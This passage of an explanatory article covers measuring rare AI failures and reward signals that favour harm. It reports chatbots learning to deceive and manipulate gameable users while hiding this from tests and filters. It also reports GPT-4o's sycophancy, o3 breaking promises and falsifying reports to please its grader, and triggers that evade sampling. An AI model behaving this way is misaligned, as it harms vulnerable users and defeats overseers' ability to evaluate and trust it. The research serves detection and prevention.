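ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

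Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each have an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest query has a p of 1 in 10,000. So −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when queries become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, −ln p falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. The aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would be about 10%, even though the developer's test would almost certainly have shown no failure with one response per query.

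Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, forecasts of the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

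Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time. The scores of typical queries apparently don't help much in predicting those of the most dangerous ones.

Even with a tenfold margin of error, a forecast can usefully show that a failure will probably occur in the first week and not the first decade. The forecasts are sensitive to chance because they are based on ten points. The largest deployments tested were only about a thousand times the size of the sample, and nobody has checked whether the line still fits at billions of queries.

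The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. In those cases, the riskiest queries in the sample may predict real failures poorly, even if the line fits well.

Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence rather than of any harmful answer. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled repeated responses and searched them for a key term, and the forecasts remained accurate.

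*Estimating Tail Risks* offers a cheaper way to measure the general probability. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that makes harmful answers more likely. They draw responses from the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P(x) and Q(x) are the chances that the original and the unsafe version produce it. This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer then counts for 0.0002, and the average is 0.0001. Five hundred responses from the unsafe version would include about 250 harmful ones, but 500 from the original would have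 a 95% chance of including none.

In the experiments, using an unsafe version of the model took 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm. The unsafe version also has to produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, or the estimate can be unreliable.

### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

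Importance sampling can also look for rare *inputs*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models that always choose the most likely next token. They estimated how often random inputs would lead a model to choose a given target token. They used targets with true probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion so that they could check the estimates with very large samples, which would be impractical to draw from a real model.

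Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target and then correct for how unlikely those inputs are. Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such inputs. One version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines every target-favoring part with every remainder, which turns 10,000 recorded activations into 100 million artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

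Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest targets, importance sampling's search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros, but it treats the two parts of each activation as independent, which they often aren't, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

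Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage. If one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is 1 in a million. On small models, this method often did better than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate, so a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

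Wu and Hilton were working at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and to train models to lower that estimate.

The center has explained why modeling activations one layer at a time can fail. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimator that doesn't retain how the first was computed treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If disagreement caused a catastrophe, this estimator would report an enormous risk where there was none. In other networks, it could report almost no risk where there was an enormous one.

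*Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal that the Alignment Research Center turned to in 2025: estimating a network's behavior from its weights more accurately than random sampling can. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a success for simple networks with random weights. Ordinary sampling with N samples is nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, the center's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error under 30%.

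These networks had not been trained, and their inputs followed a simple bell curve. Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to watch a network during training and record new structure as it forms, but says the center doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of this. The center has also spent very little time on estimates for real-world inputs. These results show that it is possible to get below a sample's detection floor for some networks, but they don't yet give developers a way to do so for a language model in use.

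### A failure with one rare trigger

Suppose the example assistant's only fault is that it always produces a harmful output when the input contains a particular phrase, which appears in 1 in 10 million inputs. With 10 million outputs a day, it produces about one harmful output a day.

The developer should expect no harmful outputs in a sample of a million here, and the rule of three correctly puts the harm rate below 1 in 333,000. But this bound applies to ordinary traffic, and an attacker who learns the phrase can cause harm every time. Deployment Simulation has the same limit, and it could not find the fault if the phrase were the name of a product that didn't exist when users wrote the sampled conversations.

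The method of Jones and colleagues works when risk rises gradually from one query to the next. With this fault, every query without the phrase has an elicitation probability at or near zero. The ten highest scores would reflect only background noise, and a line through them couldn't predict a jump to a probability of one. Importance sampling over responses wouldn't help either, because it would correctly estimate that a harmful response is very unlikely for each query without the phrase.

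A search over inputs could succeed if part of the phrase had some effect. If the first two words made the harmful response slightly more likely, the search could keep them and look for the third. But the model might respond only to the complete phrase. In the extreme case, the trigger depends on a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a near miss looks like any other input. The search then has nothing to guide it and returns zero.

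Activation extrapolation could give an estimate above zero, but not necessarily a meaningful one. If none of the recorded inputs contained the phrase, the recorded activations may contain no information about how the model responds to it. The estimate would then depend mostly on the developer's assumptions about the shape of the tail.

An estimate based on the weights is the most promising in principle, because the mechanism that responds to the phrase has to be somewhere in the network. The developer would also need to know how often the phrase occurs. The Alignment Research Center plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, because the outside world, unlike the model, hasn't been optimized to look good to the model's overseers. A phrase that is missing from the samples could still be missing from that distribution. The center also recognizes a harder case, where a deceptive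 model has information about a future input that its testers don't know about or can't produce. It hopes to build estimates that use all the information in the model, but has no method yet.

Finding the trigger is much easier for someone who has an idea of what it might be. If a red team can narrow the trigger down to 10,000 candidate phrases, it can try them all with 10,000 prompts. Random sampling would take 30 million outputs to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

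## What happens when users reward the harmful output?

In all the cases so far, a harmful output lowered the score, even if an average or a small sample hid the drop. But users sometimes rate harmful outputs higher. Someone who asks the example assistant whether the neighbors are spying on them may be pleased when it says yes.

Suppose users give harmful outputs a 10, while ordinary outputs still average 8. In this illustration, a group of 100 with one harmful output averages 8.02, slightly better than a clean group. Scoring every output separately doesn't help, because the harmful ones get some of the highest scores. Group counts and any-harm labels also fail if the same users supply them, because those users see no harm to report. An algorithm that trains on the lowest-scoring outputs would skip the harmful ones.

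When users rate harmful outputs highly, training on those ratings makes such outputs more likely. Using group averages instead of individual scores is an advantage here because it slows the increase, but it doesn't prevent it.

When group-level feedback combines accurate scores for individual outputs, it loses detail, but smaller groups or more data can make up for that. If users reward harmful outputs, the scores themselves are wrong, and collecting more of them only reinforces the error.

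### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including signals for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favor agreeable answers.

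A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 1 and gives a flattering answer 1 point less than an honest one, while users' ratings give it 2 points more. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer ends up 0.2 points behind. At a weight of 0.6, it ends up 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favor flattery wherever the same scores apply.

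OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI didn't require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch. It trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

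By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A larger A/B test would probably have given the same answer with more confidence. The sycophancy was widespread, so the problem was a metric that couldn't detect it, not a rare failure hidden in an average. A thumbs-up rate doesn't measure sycophancy, but a reader who recognizes it as a fault wouldn't need to read many responses to find it.

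In response, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

Later figures suggest that the models became less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release of GPT-5, quotes OpenAI's results. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. It also gives preliminary results from early A/B tests on real traffic, where sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. A/B tests had failed to reveal the problem in April, but this time OpenAI measured sycophancy itself instead of whether people liked the answers.

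According to the commentary, the improvement is welcome, but training against obvious sycophancy could teach models a form of it that is harder to notice. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that a further update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. An AI grader scored the tests in the addendum, so their results also depend on whether the grader recognizes the harm.

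### What real users reward

Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The same was true of those with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments or actions.

Ratings were different when there were signs that harm had occurred. If users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgments, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average, and users expressed regret in many of these conversations. But when users had come to believe something false, the share was still above average, probably because they didn't know it was false. Later feedback may therefore reveal harms that people come to regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

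These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 artificial prompts, they had it choose the best of up to 32 responses. Its choices did not change the rate of potentially distorting responses much, so it didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference for them, but it didn't correct the problem either.

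Meta tested training on such reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a response, but only about 1 response in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the predicted hearts raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

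The model became more cheerful, but it also started saying goodbye in conversations that weren't ending. People often use a heart to end a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. The reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them.

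Grouping can't explain this result, because each heart belonged to one response and the A/B test correctly detected a change of less than 3 hearts per 10,000 responses. The reactions measured warmth and farewells better than they measured answer quality.

### Learning which users to mislead

Misbehavior aimed only at the users who reward it is harder to catch than widespread sycophancy, which is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in four settings. They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win that user's positive feedback by harmful means.

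| Setting | Why the feedback is wrong | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users want approval for a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but users can't see this | To lie about the booking or steer users away from it |
| Advice on a risky action | Users who go ahead have a good experience at first | To play down the risks |
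| Politics | Users like to hear their own views | To agree with even extreme positions |

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations from the users' point of view. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then repeated the process. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although it could first arise only through random variation in the chatbot's own responses.

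Williams and colleagues first made every simulated user gameable, then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A short calculation shows why this earns the highest reward. Let g be the fraction of gameable users. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by a and lowers anyone else's by b. If the chatbot gives harmful answers to everyone, the average rating changes by

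ga − (1 − g)b

With g = 0.02 and a = b = 1, giving harmful outputs to all users produces a loss of 0.96. If the chatbot gives them only to gameable users, the change is ga, a gain of 0.02. This is a gain for any g above zero, so if the chatbot can tell the users apart, the policy that earns the most reward always includes some harm.

In practice it will make mistakes. Suppose it gives harmful answers to a fraction t of gameable users and a fraction f of the others. This pays if

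t/f > (1 − g)b / (ga)

If 2% of users are gameable and a = b, the chatbot has to be 49 times as likely to give a harmful answer to a gameable user as to anyone else. If half the users are gameable, it only has to be slightly more likely to do so.

The other 98% of users can't correct a well-targeted fault because they never see it. From their low ratings, the chatbot learns only to hide the behavior from people like them. If the example assistant learned such a policy and one in 50 of its conversations were with a gameable user, it could produce 200,000 harmful outputs a day, and its average rating would rise slightly.

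The training method may also have magnified the effect of the small group. In a round of 160 conversations, about three are with gameable users. If those three get the highest ratings, they make up nearly a third of the ten thumbs-up examples.

In the main experiment, the chatbot received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues tested other cues in groups where half the users were gameable. The chatbot learned even faster when the only cue was whether the notes suggested a user liked red or blue. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to find out who was gameable during the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. By the formula above, targeting that inaccurate would increase reward overall when half the users are gameable, but not when only 2% are.

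### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained chatbots. Even when all users were gameable during training, the scores often did not change. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

The harm in this case was not especially rare. If the chatbot misleads nearly every gameable user, someone who checks 150 ordinary conversations has a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. The tests missed it because their prompts didn't include the cues that triggered it. Replaying real conversations, as Deployment Simulation does, would supply the cues, but the grader would still have to recognize the harm.

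The researchers then added standard safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer while still encouraging harmful habits.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from telling lies about bookings that users would eventually have discovered, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination.

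The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and advice, the filter missed subtle manipulation, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception.

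A filter removes some of the wrong ratings but doesn't change what users prefer. If they prefer to be misled, any misleading answer that passes the filter will still get a high rating, and training will tend to produce more answers like it.

### How far do the simulations apply?

Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behavior can arise, not to measure how often it does. Language models supplied all the feedback, the booking tool always failed, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small models from 2024. The result for 2% of users depends less on how realistic the typical simulated user is, because it requires only that a small minority reward harmful answers in a recognizable way.

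*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) is the closest replication. It trained 11 models on versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings, and half the users were gameable. Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and targeting was −0.84) but more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings.

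To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. The correlation approached that of the therapy setting only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's validation-seeking tone.

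Safety training offered some protection. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. The training method probably also limited the harm, because it compares several responses to the same prompt, and a model that almost never produces a harmful response has little chance to learn that such responses are rewarded. Williams and colleagues instead picked extreme cases from a large pool, which gives a rare harmful response a better chance of entering the training data.

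A model's behavior before training poorly predicted its behavior afterward. Three of the Qwen models started with no measurable targeting, but one of them ended up worse than the two smallest. Of seven safety benchmarks, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted harm in the advice setting, and it didn't predict harm in the therapy setting. The study is newer than that of Williams and colleagues, but its models are not, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. It doesn't settle what would happen with current frontier models or real users.

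Someone can also corrupt the feedback deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from a single ordinary user can change how a model behaves for everyone.

### Models that side with the grader

A model might learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, which is more general than learning which answers please which users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior reward-seeking. It is hard to detect while the grader wants the same thing as the developer, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then behave identically.

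Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what the model believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then behave differently in a way that follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is giving the grader more weight than the leadership.

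They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
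| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test under only that condition would have made it look fairly trustworthy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

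They also used harmless choices, such as between two equivalent ways to write a loop in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities changed much less, so it hadn't just become more obedient in general. The size of the trend varied between tests, and the results don't show how o3 behaves after safety training.

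Another experiment applied the method to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for higher rewards. On one coding choice, the two copies of the original model differed by 33 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 86 points for the cheating version.

Grading mistakes in group-level feedback could affect more than the misgraded outputs. A model that has learned only to flatter certain users may behave well elsewhere, but a reward-seeking model could exploit any mistake it predicts the grader will make, even on a task it has never seen. It might also behave differently when it predicts that its output won't be graded.

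### Telling a coarse signal from a wrong one

A developer who finds a harmful output that the feedback missed can ask whether the same source would have caught it by scoring each output individually. If so, grouping hid the failure. If not, the source misjudged the output, and smaller groups won't help.

Group-level feedback can catch the example assistant's harmful outputs when they score 0. It can also catch the sycophantic relationship advice that Anthropic found, because Anthropic's grader had flagged those conversations individually and they looked unimportant only in the overall average. It would mostly miss GPT-4o's sycophantic responses, because users rated responses one at a time and often liked the sycophantic ones.

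The developer can test whether its usual raters recognize a kind of harm by using harmful outputs that specialists or a red team have already identified, along with harmless answers to similar prompts. The raters score each output separately, without knowing which kind it is. With 100 outputs of each kind and a typical spread of 1 point in the scores, chance would typically change the difference between the two averages by only about 0.14 points. If the harmful outputs have a clearly lower average, the raters can recognize this kind of harm. If the averages are equal, or the harmful outputs score higher, the developer needs another source of feedback.

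"The same source" has to mean the person who received the output. In the simulation with 2% gameable users, most other users would have given the harmful answers a low rating. If the developer asked randomly chosen users to rate those answers, the feedback would look reliable, even though the ratings used in training were wrong. A partial remedy may be to have people other than the recipient rate a sample of conversations, with users' permission. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses. But new raters wouldn't help with the false booking confirmations unless they could see that the booking had failed.

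Feedback can have both faults at once: the ratings can be wrong, and averaging them can hide rare harm. Wrong ratings taught the therapy chatbot to mislead a few users, and an average over all users would have made the harm look small. The developer should fix the source of the wrong ratings first, because more detailed feedback from the same users would only help the chatbot learn more quickly whom to mislead.
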